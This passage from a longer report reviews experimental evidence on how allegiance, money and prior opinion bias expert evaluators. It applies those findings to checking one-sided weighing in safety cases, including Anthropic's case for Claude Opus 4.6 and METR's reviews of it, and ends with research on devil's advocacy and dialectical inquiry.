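Selection alone can produce a large gap between opposing experts, even if no client influences their scores. Suppose that some experts habitually score more severely than others, and that each side approaches two experts and hires the one whose habits suit it better. The two sides' experts would then differ by 1.13 standard deviations on average, which is more than the largest effect in the experiment. This calculation assumes that the differences between experts are stable and that lawyers can see them in advance, and the gap shrinks if they can't. A developer that picks its own outside evaluator could likewise get a favourable review without influencing the evaluator's judgement.

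Later experiments on allegiance have had mixed results. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, report that Sauerland and colleagues produced the effect in mock experts by giving them a letter from one side. Arbiyah and colleagues could not produce it with the same materials.

In their own experiment, Otzipka and Volbert asked 159 people to judge an ambiguous allegation of child sexual abuse. Each participant first read a letter from the defence, the alleged victim's lawyer or the court. On a scale from 0 to 100, credibility ratings averaged about 20 among those working for the defence, 27 for the alleged victim's lawyer and 28 for the court. The differences were not quite statistically significant (p = .060). However, the gap between the two partisan groups was about 0.4 standard deviations, and an effect that small can easily fail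 to reach significance in a study of this size.

The effect was clearer in the participants' choice of evidence. When they listed the facts they had found most compelling, those working for the defence leaned further towards facts that undermined the allegation than those working for the victim's lawyer did (p = .047). The participants knew they were in a study, and more than half were students, so this experiment is weaker evidence about paid professionals than the American one.

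The ambiguity of the evidence also matters. Bradley McAuliff and Jeana Arter had experts evaluate a police interview with a child, and varied how suggestive the questioning was. They conclude that allegiance may be more likely when the evidence is not blatantly flawed (*Adversarial Allegiance May Be More Likely When Evidence Is Flawed*, Palo Alto University's summary of their work). That agrees with the smaller gap on the more standardised instrument, which left the forensic experts less room for interpretation.

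### Money

Auditors have a stake much like a safety consultant's, because the company they audit is also their client. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 auditors at one of the four largest American accounting firms five invented problems that the accounting rules did not settle. Half read that the company had hired them, and half that they were working for an outside investor considering investing in it.

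Auditors working for the company approved its accounting 29 per cent of the time, and those working for the investor 21 per cent (p = .037). The standardised difference is about 0.37. The effect may be larger in real audits, because these auditors had reasons to be careful. The title on their consent form included the words "Auditor independence and bias", and they had recently left Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that closed after a conviction for obstructing justice. But the problems were hypothetical, and one result at p = .037 is modest evidence. The unbiased rate may also differ from 21 per cent, because an investor loses more from inflated accounts than from understated ones, which may have made the investor's auditors more inclined to reject the accounting.

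Auditors have a relationship with the clients who pay them, and Moore and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the relationship from that of the fee in two experiments, each with 112 paid volunteers. The volunteers worked in groups of four on the sale of an invented company, as a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. After advising their clients, the agents gave a valuation that only the experimenter would see. They earned an extra $3 if it came within $3 million of the $14 million set by a panel of eight professors. The agents also estimated how far their role had shifted their valuation.

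| Experiment and client | Average private valuation | Shift the agents admitted to |
|---|---|---|
| Second experiment, buyer | $9.8m | $0.13m lower |
| Second experiment, seller | $17.6m | $0.89m higher |
| Third experiment, buyer | $11.3m | $0.61m lower |
| Third experiment, seller | $16.5m | $1.14m higher |

In the second experiment, some agents earned a flat fee, some earned more if their client got a better price, and some depended on the client for a bonus afterwards. The form of pay did not significantly affect the agents' private valuations, and those on a flat fee also favoured their clients. In the third experiment, every agent earned a flat fee, and the gap remained. Moore and colleagues concluded that answering to a partisan mattered more than the money.

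That conclusion about money is weaker than the finding that agents took their client's side. The 56 agents were split between two sides and three forms of pay, so each combination had only about nine people, and the comparison could have missed a considerable effect. The sums were also only a few dollars, so the result is weak evidence of what losing a contract would do.

Some of the gap could be reasonable, since each agent had read the client's own valuation and might have treated it as information. The agents' private valuations followed the clients' figures closely, but the side an agent worked for still made a difference after Moore and colleagues accounted for those figures.

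Far more money depends on drug trials. Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017), in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, combined 75 papers comparing company-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with studies with other funding. The company-funded studies reported favourable efficacy results 1.27 times as often. If 60 in 100 studies with other funding favoured a product, about 76 in 100 company-funded studies would.

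This ratio reflects much more than biased judgement. Companies may get favourable results honestly, because they mostly fund trials of products they have good reason to think will work and can afford trials large enough to detect a real benefit. A company can also compare its drug with a weak rival or leave a disappointing trial unpublished. Each published result may then be accurate, even though the published results are misleading as a whole.

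Lundh and colleagues report that standard checks of a trial's methods did not explain the difference. A reviewer could therefore pass every study on those checks and still end up with a body of evidence biased towards the sponsor. The same could happen to an inspector who checks each test in a safety case but never asks how the developer chose the tests.

A smaller comparison in the review comes closer to measuring judgement, because a sponsor's choice of drug or rival treatment does not readily explain why a study's conclusions would depart from its own results. Conclusions agreed with results 0.83 times as often in company-funded studies as in other studies. If 90 in 100 independent studies had matching results and conclusions, about 75 in 100 company-funded ones would. However, only six papers made this comparison, and the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.70 to 0.98, so the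 true difference could be very small. The ratio also does not show whom the mismatches favoured.

### Attachment to a method or a result

Psychotherapy researchers often test a treatment that they invented, trained in or have defended in print. They call this researcher allegiance, and their position closely resembles that of an engineer evaluating their own safety method. *Researcher allegiance in psychotherapy outcome research* (Munder, Brütsch and colleagues, 2013) combined 30 meta-analyses, each a statistical summary of many trials. The correlation between researchers' allegiance to a treatment and how well it did was 0.26, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

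A correlation of that size leaves most of the variation between trials unexplained. If allegiance and outcome both follow bell curves, a trial by researchers with above-average allegiance has about a 58 per cent chance of an above-average result, compared with 50 per cent if the two were unrelated. The correlation describes differences between whole trials, so it is not comparable with the standardised differences between individual experts.

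These researchers were not randomly assigned their loyalties, so the correlation could have explanations other than bias. Researchers may favour a therapy because they have seen it work. They may also deliver it better than they deliver the rival treatment, in which case their patients' improvement is real, but other therapists would not get the same results with it.

In *Is the allegiance effect an epiphenomenon of true efficacy differences between treatments?*, Thomas Munder and other researchers tested whether allegiance simply follows the better treatment. If so, allegiance and outcome should have been unrelated in the trials they examined. They found a substantial association and concluded that allegiance should count as a cause of the results. Their test is evidence against one innocent explanation, but it doesn't rule out another, that enthusiasts deliver their favoured treatment more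 skilfully.

People who write meta-analyses have allegiances too. Munder and colleagues found that the correlation varied with how attached the reviewers were to the hypothesis that allegiance biases research, so the average of 0.26 may itself be somewhat biased by reviewers' allegiances.

Experiments on peer review avoid the problem that evaluators choose their own loyalties, because the experimenter can change a manuscript's result without changing its method. Mahoney's reviewers favoured manuscripts whose results suited their approach to therapy, and Koehler's scientists favoured those that fit their views on telepathy. *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026) describes two more such experiments, both on politics.

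Abramowitz and colleagues sent psychologists a paper on student activists who had occupied a campus building. The activists had higher well-being than other students in one version and lower well-being in the other. Left-leaning psychologists rated the paper more highly when the activists had higher well-being. Finseraas and colleagues showed Norwegian researchers an invented study of relations between a majority and minorities. Those who read a version with a left-liberal conclusion judged its research design more favourably.

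These are the most direct demonstrations that a welcome result improves an expert's opinion of a method, because only the paper's result changed. They are less useful for estimating how many verdicts would change. A reviewer can give an unwelcome paper a somewhat lower mark and still recommend it, just as an assessor can think less of a test and still accept the safety case.

### Prior opinion

Analysts make dozens of choices before a peer reviewer sees their finished work. To observe the effect of those choices, the sociologist Nate Breznau and two colleagues, Rinke and Wuttke, gave 71 teams (158 researchers) the same survey data and asked them whether immigration reduces public support for social welfare programmes. Before the analysis began, every researcher said whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed.

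The teams produced 1,253 estimates, ranging from strongly negative to strongly positive, and no two teams reported the same set of numbers. Breznau and his colleagues concluded that the researchers' characteristics did not explain the variation.

Breznau later changed his mind. He and the economist George Borjas argued that the original analysis had hidden the effect of ideology by holding the teams' methods constant. If ideology affects results by leading researchers to choose different methods, comparing only researchers who used the same methods removes the effect being studied. Similarly, a study of whether drivers in a hurry have more accidents would miss the effect of speeding if it compared only drivers travelling at the same speed.

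Without that restriction, Borjas and Breznau found that teams in favour of immigration tended to report more positive effects on public support, and teams against it more negative ones. After adjustments for the researchers' skills, experience and disciplines, the gap was enough to move an estimate from the 16th percentile of all results to the 63rd. Combinations of five choices accounted for about two thirds of the gap. These included which countries to study and whether to count all immigrants living in a country or only net arrivals each year. Each option is defensible, so someone reading a single team's report would have had no obvious reason to object.

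The size of the gap is very uncertain. Only nine of the 71 teams were against immigration, and before the adjustments the two camps' average estimates differed little. Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, reported that Borjas and Breznau's coding of one variable in effect excluded 80 estimates from four teams. Those estimates contradicted the hypothesis, and with them restored the effect of ideology was no longer statistically significant.

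The blog post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research* quotes a wider check from the same critique, in which 81 of 84 alternative models showed no detectable effect. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, replied that there was no coding error and that nothing in the critique required a correction. In their original paper's own check of 883 models, 88 per cent showed an effect at a lenient significance threshold.

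Two careful pairs of researchers tested the same result on the same data and reached opposite conclusions, because each pair decided for itself which alternative analyses were reasonable. The study can't reliably estimate how much opinion influenced the teams' results, because there were so few teams on one side and the effect depends on how the researchers' disciplines are classified. Even an undisputed correlation wouldn't have established the cause, since nobody assigned the researchers their views.

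The spread of the 1,253 estimates is not in dispute, and it matters for safety cases whatever its cause. If ordinary choices of method can produce nearly any answer, an evaluator who reads every result correctly can still reach a preferred one. This dataset does not settle whether experts use that freedom in favour of their own opinions.

The teams also graded one another's methods from written descriptions, without seeing the results or knowing whose work it was. Moderate teams got the best marks on average and pro-immigration teams the worst. This could mean that blind reviewers can recognise a slanted design before seeing its results. But the moderates tended to use more conventional methods, so the reviewers may only have been rewarding familiar methods.

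### Whether expertise or awareness protects people

Experience seems to offer little protection against bias. Pacific Standard reports that the size of the gap among the forensic experts was unrelated to their experience, specialty or attitudes to sex offenders. Moore and colleagues found that neither age nor years in the job affected the auditors' answers. But their sample was young and averaged five years' experience, so it was only a limited test of the effect of a long career.

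Professional ability does not remove the bias either, since the forensic experts had doctorates or medical degrees and still showed it. Ability might reduce the bias, though. In the company-sale experiments, the agents were ordinary volunteers, and the two sides differed by more than a standard deviation, much more than the auditors did. But the agents had a different task, and most of them sat next to their client, so the comparison can't show that the auditors' training helped.

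People who know about the bias tend to underestimate how much it affects them. The agents accepted that their role had influenced them, rating the bias in their private valuations at an average of 4.6 on a scale from 0 to 10. But when buyers' agents in the second experiment were asked for an amount, they put the shift at $0.13 million, although their valuations averaged $4.2 million below the panel's. In the third experiment, 57 per cent of agents bet that they were within $1.5 million of the panel, but only 25 per cent were. Many agents could not tell that they were inaccurate, which limits the use of rewarding them for accuracy.

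Murrie and colleagues later sent the forensic experts their scores so that they could compare themselves with the others. Daniel Murrie told Pacific Standard that when his team asked who was most vulnerable to allegiance, experts in the public sector named private practitioners, older experts named younger ones, and newcomers named experienced ones. *Improving Criminal Responsibility Determinations Using Structured Professional Judgment* describes surveys with the same pattern, in which forensic evaluators saw more bias in their colleagues than in themselves and recommended willpower and introspection as remedies.

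An evaluator's sincere assurance that a fee or a friendship made no difference is therefore weak evidence that it didn't. The evaluator may have tried hard to be fair and failed, with no way of knowing it.

### Applying the results to safety cases

These professionals judged offenders, company accounts, therapies and statistics. The findings apply to someone judging a railway signal or an AI system only if the work is similar in the ways that affected the findings.

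A stake can bias an evaluator only if the decision leaves room for judgement. It should have more influence on whether an assessor calls a hazard tolerable or a developer's documentation adequate than on whether they record that a component passed a pressure test. Safety cases contain both kinds of decision, and the top claim usually depends on the kind that requires more judgement.

The evaluator must also know which answer the client wants, and with a safety case this is rarely in doubt. The stake is also usually larger than in the laboratory. The forensic experts earned $100 a file from a client they had just met, whereas an AI developer's own safety staff depend on the developer for their salaries and careers.

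Training might reduce this bias, because safety engineers learn to look for failures. German courts similarly require experts to rule out other explanations before calling an allegation credible, and in Otzipka and Volbert's experiment the average rating was low in every group. Even so, the participants working for the defence chose more one-sided evidence. Caution may therefore lower everyone's ratings without removing the differences between people who work for different clients.

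If the conditions hold, the auditors' figures roughly indicate how a reviewer's stake affects the strength of an approval as evidence of safety. Suppose a reviewer approves 90 per cent of safe systems, whether working for an investor or the developer, but approves 21 per cent of unsafe systems when working for the investor and 29 per cent when working for the developer. The likelihood ratio of an approval is then about 4.3 (0.90/0.21) for the investor's reviewer and about 3.1 (0.90/0.29) for the developer's. Someone who began at even odds should be 81 per cent confident that the system is safe after the investor's reviewer approves it, and 76 per cent confident after the developer's does.

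That is a modest loss. If the stake instead shifted the reviewer's judgement by 0.85 standard deviations, the largest effect among the forensic experts, the approval rate for unsafe systems would rise from 21 per cent to about 52 per cent. With the approval rate for safe systems still at 90 per cent, an approval would justify only about 63 per cent confidence that a system is safe.

In court, each side can hire its own expert, so a judge may hear two opinions biased in opposite directions. Most safety cases lack this partial safeguard. The author, the developer's internal reviewers and a consultant who hopes for another contract all have reasons to favour the same conclusion, and adding more of them does not cancel the bias.

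## Finding one-sided weighing in a finished safety case

Someone reading a finished safety case can check whether the author treated welcome and unwelcome results alike. The reader can't see how much the author wanted a particular answer, and the author may not know how much that preference affected the case. The questions below start with single results and end with the top claim.

| Question | Warning sign | Possible innocent explanation |
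|---|---|---|
| Would the author have followed up this result if it had come out the other way? | Only unwelcome results led to reruns, interviews or corrections | The unwelcome results contained a visible fault |
| Did the author set the threshold beforehand? | There is no number, or the number has moved | Experts found a mistake in the old threshold |
| What result would have changed the conclusion? | Every result leads to the same verdict | The test could only ever rule a danger out |
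| Which tests did the author run but not report? | Tests from the plan or the last edition have vanished | The tests no longer told systems apart, or the results are secret |
| Does the evidence support the broad claim or only a narrower one? | The top claim covers more than anyone tested | Another document supplies the missing step |

Most of these signs, and several of the innocent explanations for them, appear in the case that the AI developer Anthropic made for Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model in February 2026.

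### The survey of 16 staff

One of Anthropic's safety thresholds is the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. If a model crosses it, Anthropic must argue in writing that it has dealt with the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals. Claude Opus 4.6 had passed most of the automated tests meant to show that a model was below the threshold. Anthropic explained in the system card, the document that accompanies a new model, that it therefore based its decision about the threshold mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff.

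In the survey, eleven people thought three months of improvements to the software around the model were unlikely to make it a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. Three thought this was likely, and two thought the model could already do the job.

Anthropic then contacted the five who had given the unwelcome answer. Several had also given answers that seemed inconsistent with it, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. According to the system card, all five either had been judging an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection. Anthropic summarised the survey as 0 of 16. The system card also gives the original answers, but the evidence table in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers all its models, gives only the final result, that no participant believed the model met the threshold.

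In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, objected to the "0 of 16" wording. It thought the wording somewhat overstated the result, and that contacting only those five might have pressured them to change their answers, though it was very unsure how much this had mattered. By May it had read summaries of the conversations, and it reported no reason to think the pressure was strong.

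METR also learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question again. Anthropic had counted this person as a no, and told METR that they were "clearly answering something different". The accurate result, in METR's view, was that fifteen people put the chance below 50 per cent and one gave no direct answer.

The follow-up has an innocent explanation, since an inconsistent answer is a good reason to go back to someone. But that applies equally to an inconsistent no. Staff estimated that the model had raised their productivity by anything from 30 to 700 per cent, and someone near the top of that range who still answered no would also have been worth contacting. Anthropic's account of the survey doesn't mention any such check on the other eleven. Anthropic also contacted all five people who had answered yes, although only some of them had given surprising answers elsewhere.

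If equal follow-up had given each of the eleven an independent 10 per cent chance of switching to yes, an average of 1.1 would have switched, and the chance of at least one switch would have been 1 − 0.9¹¹, or about 69 per cent. The 10 per cent is an assumption, since nobody has measured the real figure. If it were 2 per cent, the chance of at least one switch would fall to about 20 per cent.

The true rate may be close to zero. People who misread the question as describing an easier threshold could answer yes by mistake but not no, because anyone who expects a model to fail an easy test should expect it to fail a harder one. The calculation therefore casts doubt on the word "none", but not on the finding that most of the staff surveyed thought the model fell short.

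Anthropic had also changed whom it asked. Earlier surveys concentrated on the heaviest users of its models, while this one included people from general research and maintenance roles. Anthropic explained that heavy users may have work that is unusually easy to automate, though it acknowledged that people with little experience of a model are poor judges of it. Either choice is defensible, but the new one probably made yes answers less common, so the result is not directly comparable with those of earlier surveys.

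### Thresholds and results that would have changed the verdict

Anthropic set no pass mark for the survey, but wrote that it would broadly expect a model over the threshold to get many yes answers across most or all parts of the company. Five of the 16 first answers were yes, and a reader can't tell whether Anthropic would have counted that as "many".

A changed threshold is easier to check, because the reader can apply both the old and new versions. In one trial, Anthropic asked experts with doctorates to write a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus, with the model's help. Graders counted critical failures out of a possible 18, and fewer failures meant a more dangerous model. In earlier rounds, an average below 4.5 would have been an important warning. Anthropic lowered that figure to 1.8 after further analysis and advice from experts, so a model now has to be more helpful to trigger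 the warning. The change favours the developer, but it didn't affect this result, because people using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 failures, which is above both thresholds.

Dates can also help, because authors may write a safety case after the fact, as Hawkins warns. A threshold in a dated test plan is much better evidence than the same number in the final document.

One question about the automated research tests is what result would have changed the conclusion. On one set, Anthropic had chosen 0.6 as the score below which it could confidently rule out that a model had reached the capability threshold. Opus 4.6 scored 0.612. Anthropic had specified that a higher score would call for closer scrutiny, not that it would prove the model dangerous, which is reasonable for a test of that kind. For example, if every model over the threshold would pass, and so would nine in ten models under it, a fail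 would show that a model was under the threshold, but a pass would reduce the odds of that by only a tenth.

Low scores on the automated tests would have made it easy to rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, but the scores were high and Anthropic relied on the survey instead. It let the eleven welcome survey answers stand and followed up on the five unwelcome ones with conversations. Each step is defensible on its own, but together they resemble the behaviour of an evaluator who keeps testing until the results look favourable. Anthropic also did not specify in advance what survey result would have made it conclude that the model had crossed the threshold.

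In its March review, METR asked for more falsifiable predictions about the long tasks that Opus 4.6 could and could not complete. For example, a developer might predict that the model would fail to complete at least eight of ten named week-long projects without help. Anyone could then check whether the prediction was wrong.

Anthropic acknowledged much of this. It called its case "more tenuous than for any previous model" and said it was in a "gray zone". It also wrote a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. Crossing the threshold would have required this kind of argument, so Anthropic avoided less work by reaching the favourable verdict than it might seem.

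### Missing tests

A reader can find unreported tests by comparing the results with the test plan, the previous edition, or the case for a similar system. Anthropic disclosed that it had left out biological-risk tests on which the previous model had already reached the ceiling. It also does not publish the results of nuclear-risk tests run with the US Department of Energy, because those results are sensitive.

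Dropping a test that every recent model passes is sensible. But if a developer only retires tests that have stopped supporting its conclusion, the remaining evidence will look more favourable over time. The reader should therefore ask what replaced the retired tests. In this case it was a survey, which was weaker evidence than a scored test.

The Opus 4.6 system card is inconsistent about how much the retired tests mattered. In one passage Anthropic called a set of automated research tests "load-bearing", and in another it wrote that it did not use automated tests to rule out the threshold. The first passage may be left over from an earlier card. A reader who finds such a mismatch should still ask when the tests lost their role and whether anyone had seen the scores by then.

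Selective reporting can also favour caution. Anthropic tested several versions of the model during training and based its final assessment of dangerous abilities on the highest score any version achieved. A reader who noticed only that some scores were missing could easily mistake this for a bias towards judging the model safe.

### From a narrow result to a broad claim

Anthropic's top claim was that AI automating research and development posed a very low risk of catastrophe. The survey measured something much narrower, and METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) examined the steps from the survey to that claim.

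The lowest answer on the survey's main question was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent. All 16 people would have ticked that box even if each thought there was a 40 per cent chance that the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher. The survey could therefore support "probably not" but not "very unlikely". METR recommended adding an option such as "below 1 per cent", or letting people write in any percentage.

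The wording may also have steered the answers. The survey's title referred to the safety level in question, and staff read in the introduction that the survey was one of the main inputs to the decision. The main question was in a table about abilities that "we don't expect to see" within three months. METR considered these faults and the small sample minor. It was more worried that people are poor judges of how AI affects their own work, as it had found in earlier trials with software developers.

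The next step in the argument is sound, because a model that cannot replace an entry-level researcher cannot replace a whole research staff. But METR pointed out that AI could greatly speed up research without replacing everyone, for instance if it did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people chose the direction. Anthropic also treated AI research as an early indicator for other fields, such as weapons development. METR thought this was probably right but wanted an explicit argument for it.

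METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated any dangerous field. It would probably have disagreed if it had only had the evidence in Anthropic's original report. A reader who finds one-sided weighing therefore has grounds to reject the argument for a conclusion, but not to assume that the conclusion is false.

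In its summary of the May review, METR said it expected Anthropic to revise the public report to disclose that one respondent never directly answered, and to add that the survey had asked only about "modest" improvements to the surrounding software.

Anthropic handled its next survey differently, reporting the answers without contacting any respondents. The results appeared in the system card for a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, a month after METR first raised the problem. One of 18 staff thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50 per cent chance of being able to within three months. Anthropic added that it suspected the numbers would fall after a "clarifying dialogue". Unwelcome answers made up 28 per cent of the total, close to the 31 per cent who had first answered yes about Opus 4.6.

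Although the survey had become more even-handed, it was no longer the main evidence. Anthropic based its verdict on Mythos Preview mainly on its own extensive daily use of the model, as judged by the company officer responsible for the policy. It gave examples of the model's mistakes but acknowledged that the basis for this judgement was hard to show to outsiders. The decision therefore depended more than before on evidence that readers could not check.

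### Fallacies in real safety cases

A safety case can also contain bad reasoning even when it reports all its evidence fairly. *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, 2006) counts the reasoning errors in three real safety cases. One supported a plan to reduce the vertical distance between aircraft over Europe, another concerned a proposed store for radioactive waste in Swiss clay, and the third was a preliminary case for European airspace as a whole. Two of the researchers read each case separately and then agreed on a final list of errors.

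| Fault | Aircraft separation | Waste store | Whole airspace | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons that do not support the claim | 16 | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| Ambiguous or misleading language | 4 | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| Distracting side issue | 1 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Missing key evidence | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Generalising from too little evidence | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Wrong conclusion drawn | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Assuming the whole is safe because the parts are | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
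| All faults | 29 | 2 | 14 | 45 |

The case for aircraft separation, for example, claimed that there was enough direct evidence that the design of the flight crews' training was valid, but three of its four reasons established only that someone had specified parts of the training. In the waste store case, a panel of experts chose which scenarios to analyse, but the authors did not list the ones the panel had rejected, which is the same problem as not reporting a test.

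These counts can't show how common fallacies are in safety cases generally. The researchers chose the three cases from eight public ones because non-specialists could follow them, and two of the three were preliminary. Only eight of the 45 faults appeared on both readers' lists, partly because one reader stopped marking a fault that kept recurring. They also withdrew one accusation after deciding the reasoning was sound. A single reader with a checklist should expect to miss some faults and report others that aren't there.

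Fallacies are also poor evidence of bias. Almost every step in a safety case is meant to show that the system is safe, so a careless mistake will usually favour that conclusion too, whatever the author wanted. Greenwell and colleagues assumed that authors were not trying to deceive anyone. They left "wishful thinking" out of their final list of 33 fallacies because an author is very unlikely to give wanting a claim to be true as a reason for believing it. The closest entry to confirmation bias on their list is ignoring available counter-evidence, and a reader can find that only by knowing what evidence was available.

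### Problems that are not in the document

If a safety case records no doubts, its format may be the reason. Many authors use Goal Structuring Notation, which sets out claims and evidence in a diagram. Hobbs (2019), in *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation*, complains that the notation has few ways to express doubt and cannot mark one piece of evidence as more important than another. He cites his earlier experiment on whether the notation affects the structure of the argument as some evidence that it encourages confirmation bias.

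Hobbs worked at BlackBerry QNX, which makes operating systems for safety-critical products. Between 2010 and 2016 it prepared six safety cases for its operating system, all of which satisfied the auditors. For the 2018 case, the company asked its engineers how the evidence might be wrong, and found more than 20 problems that the earlier work had missed. Some were trivial, but others took time to fix and led to 13 formal requests to the certifying body for permission to correct them later.

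One of the problems concerned a rule that programmers must publish the results of an automated check whenever they submit a code change. When the company had asked programmers whether they followed the rule, they had said yes, and an audit of random samples found the same. When the company later asked whether they could recall anyone breaking the rule, some remembered that people did not always publish new results after revising a change. They had been uneasy about this for some time but had never had a good opportunity to mention it.

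This is one company's account of its own product, and a fresh look by any method might have found some of the same problems. Hobbs found no intent to mislead in the earlier cases. But the programmers knew about the lapse and nobody had asked them the right question, so no reader could have discovered it from a safety case that recorded a sincere answer and a clean audit.

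## Assigning a devil's advocate or recruiting a real dissenter

The BlackBerry programmers mentioned the lapse only when the company asked a question that invited bad news. An evaluation team can seek out bad news by assigning a devil's advocate or recruiting an authentic dissenter, someone who argues against the group's conclusion because they believe it is wrong.

The term "devil's advocate" comes from the Catholic Church, which in 1587 began having someone argue against each candidate for sainthood. Charlan Nemeth, a social psychologist at Berkeley and the best-known critic of the technique, tells the story in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), an extract from her book. The Church abolished the traditional post in 1983. When it later considered Mother Teresa, it invited the writer Christopher Hitchens, who had called her a fraud, to make the case against her.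 Hitchens believed his argument, but the Church decided it was irrelevant.

### What the advocate does

Much of the evidence comes from research on business strategy. Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986), in *Group Approaches for Improving Strategic Decision Making*, had groups of business students recommend a course of action for a company described in a written case. Some groups used devil's advocacy, which had four steps:

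1. Half the group writes a recommendation and lists the assumptions behind it.
2. The other half criticises both, but doesn't have to propose anything better.
3. The first half revises its work and submits it again, and the halves repeat this until they agree on the assumptions.
4. The whole group then agrees on a recommendation.

Other groups used dialectical inquiry, in which half the group writes a plan and the other half writes a rival plan based on opposite assumptions. The two halves debate until they agree on which assumptions to keep, then base a recommendation on those. The remaining groups used consensus, discussing the case together until they reached a decision everyone could accept.

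With the insulin pump, a devil's advocate might object that nobody has shown the hazard log to be complete. In dialectical inquiry, the second subgroup would have to assume the log is incomplete and write a plan on that basis, such as delaying the release and searching the records of other pumps. The management researcher Richard Cosier saw the need for an alternative plan as the fundamental difference between the methods. He suggested that a group might get the benefit of examining its assumptions without an alternative plan.

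Other experimenters have used the name "devil's advocate" for much smaller interventions. In some studies, one member of a three-person group plays the part. In others, a participant working alone reads either a written critique of an expert's advice or objections that the experimenter's accomplice types from a script. Only the first procedure above requires the group to revise its work until the critics accept the assumptions.

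The term "devil's advocate" can also refer to people who are not playing a role. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2015) uses it for a team member or small minority who notices a disagreement that others miss and raises it tactfully. Its evidence, from 120 student teams and a survey of 41 existing teams, is therefore closer to evidence about authentic dissent than about assigned devil's advocates.

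### Evidence for the role

In the 1986 experiment, groups using either conflict method produced better assumptions and recommendations than consensus groups. But members of consensus groups were more satisfied, more willing to keep working together and more inclined to accept the group's decision.

Business students have little experience of such decisions, so the next experiment used middle managers whose careers were advancing quickly. Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, again found that both conflict methods produced significantly better decisions than consensus. Managers using the conflict methods also reported rethinking their assumptions more, and again accepted the final decision less readily. With practice, all three kinds of group made better decisions in less time.

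For an evaluation team, lower acceptance may be partly a benefit, because people who have just heard serious objections to a safety case should be less sure of it. It becomes a problem if the engineers resent the decision they have to carry out.

Conflict methods may lead to better decisions because consensus wastes members' ability. Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, compared each group's work with what its members produced individually. Groups using the conflict methods did significantly better than their average member, while consensus groups did not. Four safety engineers seeking consensus might therefore do little better than one of them chosen at random.

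Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis compared the methods with a different baseline, a single expert's unchallenged advice. He found that devil's advocacy did better than the expert's advice, and that neither conflict method did better than the other. This baseline resembles a manager accepting a consultant's report, and some safety cases pass review in a way that is closer to that than to a four-person discussion.

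### What "decision quality" meant

A business case has no known correct answer, so judges in the 1986 experiment rated the assumptions and recommendations each group had written. A group that has just been criticised will probably write a more thorough document, and judges may reward the thoroughness even if the plan would work no better in practice. The groups also had only the written case and could not collect more evidence. A higher rating therefore reflects better reasoning about the evidence supplied, or better wording, and the ratings cannot fully separate the two.

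Forecasting experiments don't need judges to rate quality. A person reads some advice and predicts a number from several clues, and the experimenter, who knows the correct answer, measures the error. Schweiger and Finger (1984) noted that much of the early debate over the two conflict methods relied on tasks of this kind. They also found signs that the order in which people read the material affected the results, which raised serious questions about how earlier researchers had set up the methods. Because each forecaster works alone, we can learn little from these experiments about how a team will treat a colleague who writes a critique.

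A third approach, the hidden profile, is a group task with a correct answer. All the members know some facts in common, and each also knows facts that nobody else does. The shared facts favour a poor option, and the group can find the best one only by pooling the rest. The Nimrod ground crew and the BlackBerry programmers were in a similar position, since they knew things that the people who wrote the safety case did not.

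*Uncovering hidden profiles* (Waddell, Roberto and Yoon, 2013) compared devil's advocacy with free discussion on a task of this kind. Groups with a devil's advocate made better choices, but they also had more affective conflict, meaning personal friction rather than disagreement about the task. Waddell, Roberto and Yoon warned that the benefit might shrink when the best option was harder to see, and recommended the role only for teams already used to constructive criticism.

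This is better evidence than a judge's rating, because a group can't reach the right answer just by writing better. But it still concerns facts that someone in the group already knew. Discussion couldn't have revealed the pump's allergy risk if nobody in the group had heard of it.

### Whether a rival plan helps

Experiments comparing devil's advocacy with dialectical inquiry have produced conflicting results. In a 1986 experiment, dialectical inquiry led to better assumptions than devil's advocacy. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro (1994), in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, found the opposite in 25 groups, although the devil's advocacy groups took longer. Valacich and Schwenk (1995), in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, found that groups using devil's advocacy considered more options and chose a better one than groups using dialectical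 inquiry or an expert's advice.

*The Boundaries Extended* (1991) describes two experiments in which final-year students and experienced managers ran companies in a business game. Dialectical inquiry left their companies better placed for the long term than devil's advocacy or consensus did, and players were more satisfied with it.

*Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making* (Fjermestad, 2019) reviewed 52 studies from fifty years of this research. Experiments tended to favour devil's advocacy, while case and field studies in companies supported dialectical inquiry. Fjermestad pointed out that managers led the process in the companies, while the experiments mostly used leaderless groups of students. That may explain the difference, but a case study can't rule out that a company that did well after adopting a method would have done well without it. In his earlier experiment,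 *Virtual Group Strategic Decision Making Using Structured Conflict and Consensus Approaches*, groups that met online made no better decisions with dialectical inquiry than with a constructive form of consensus.

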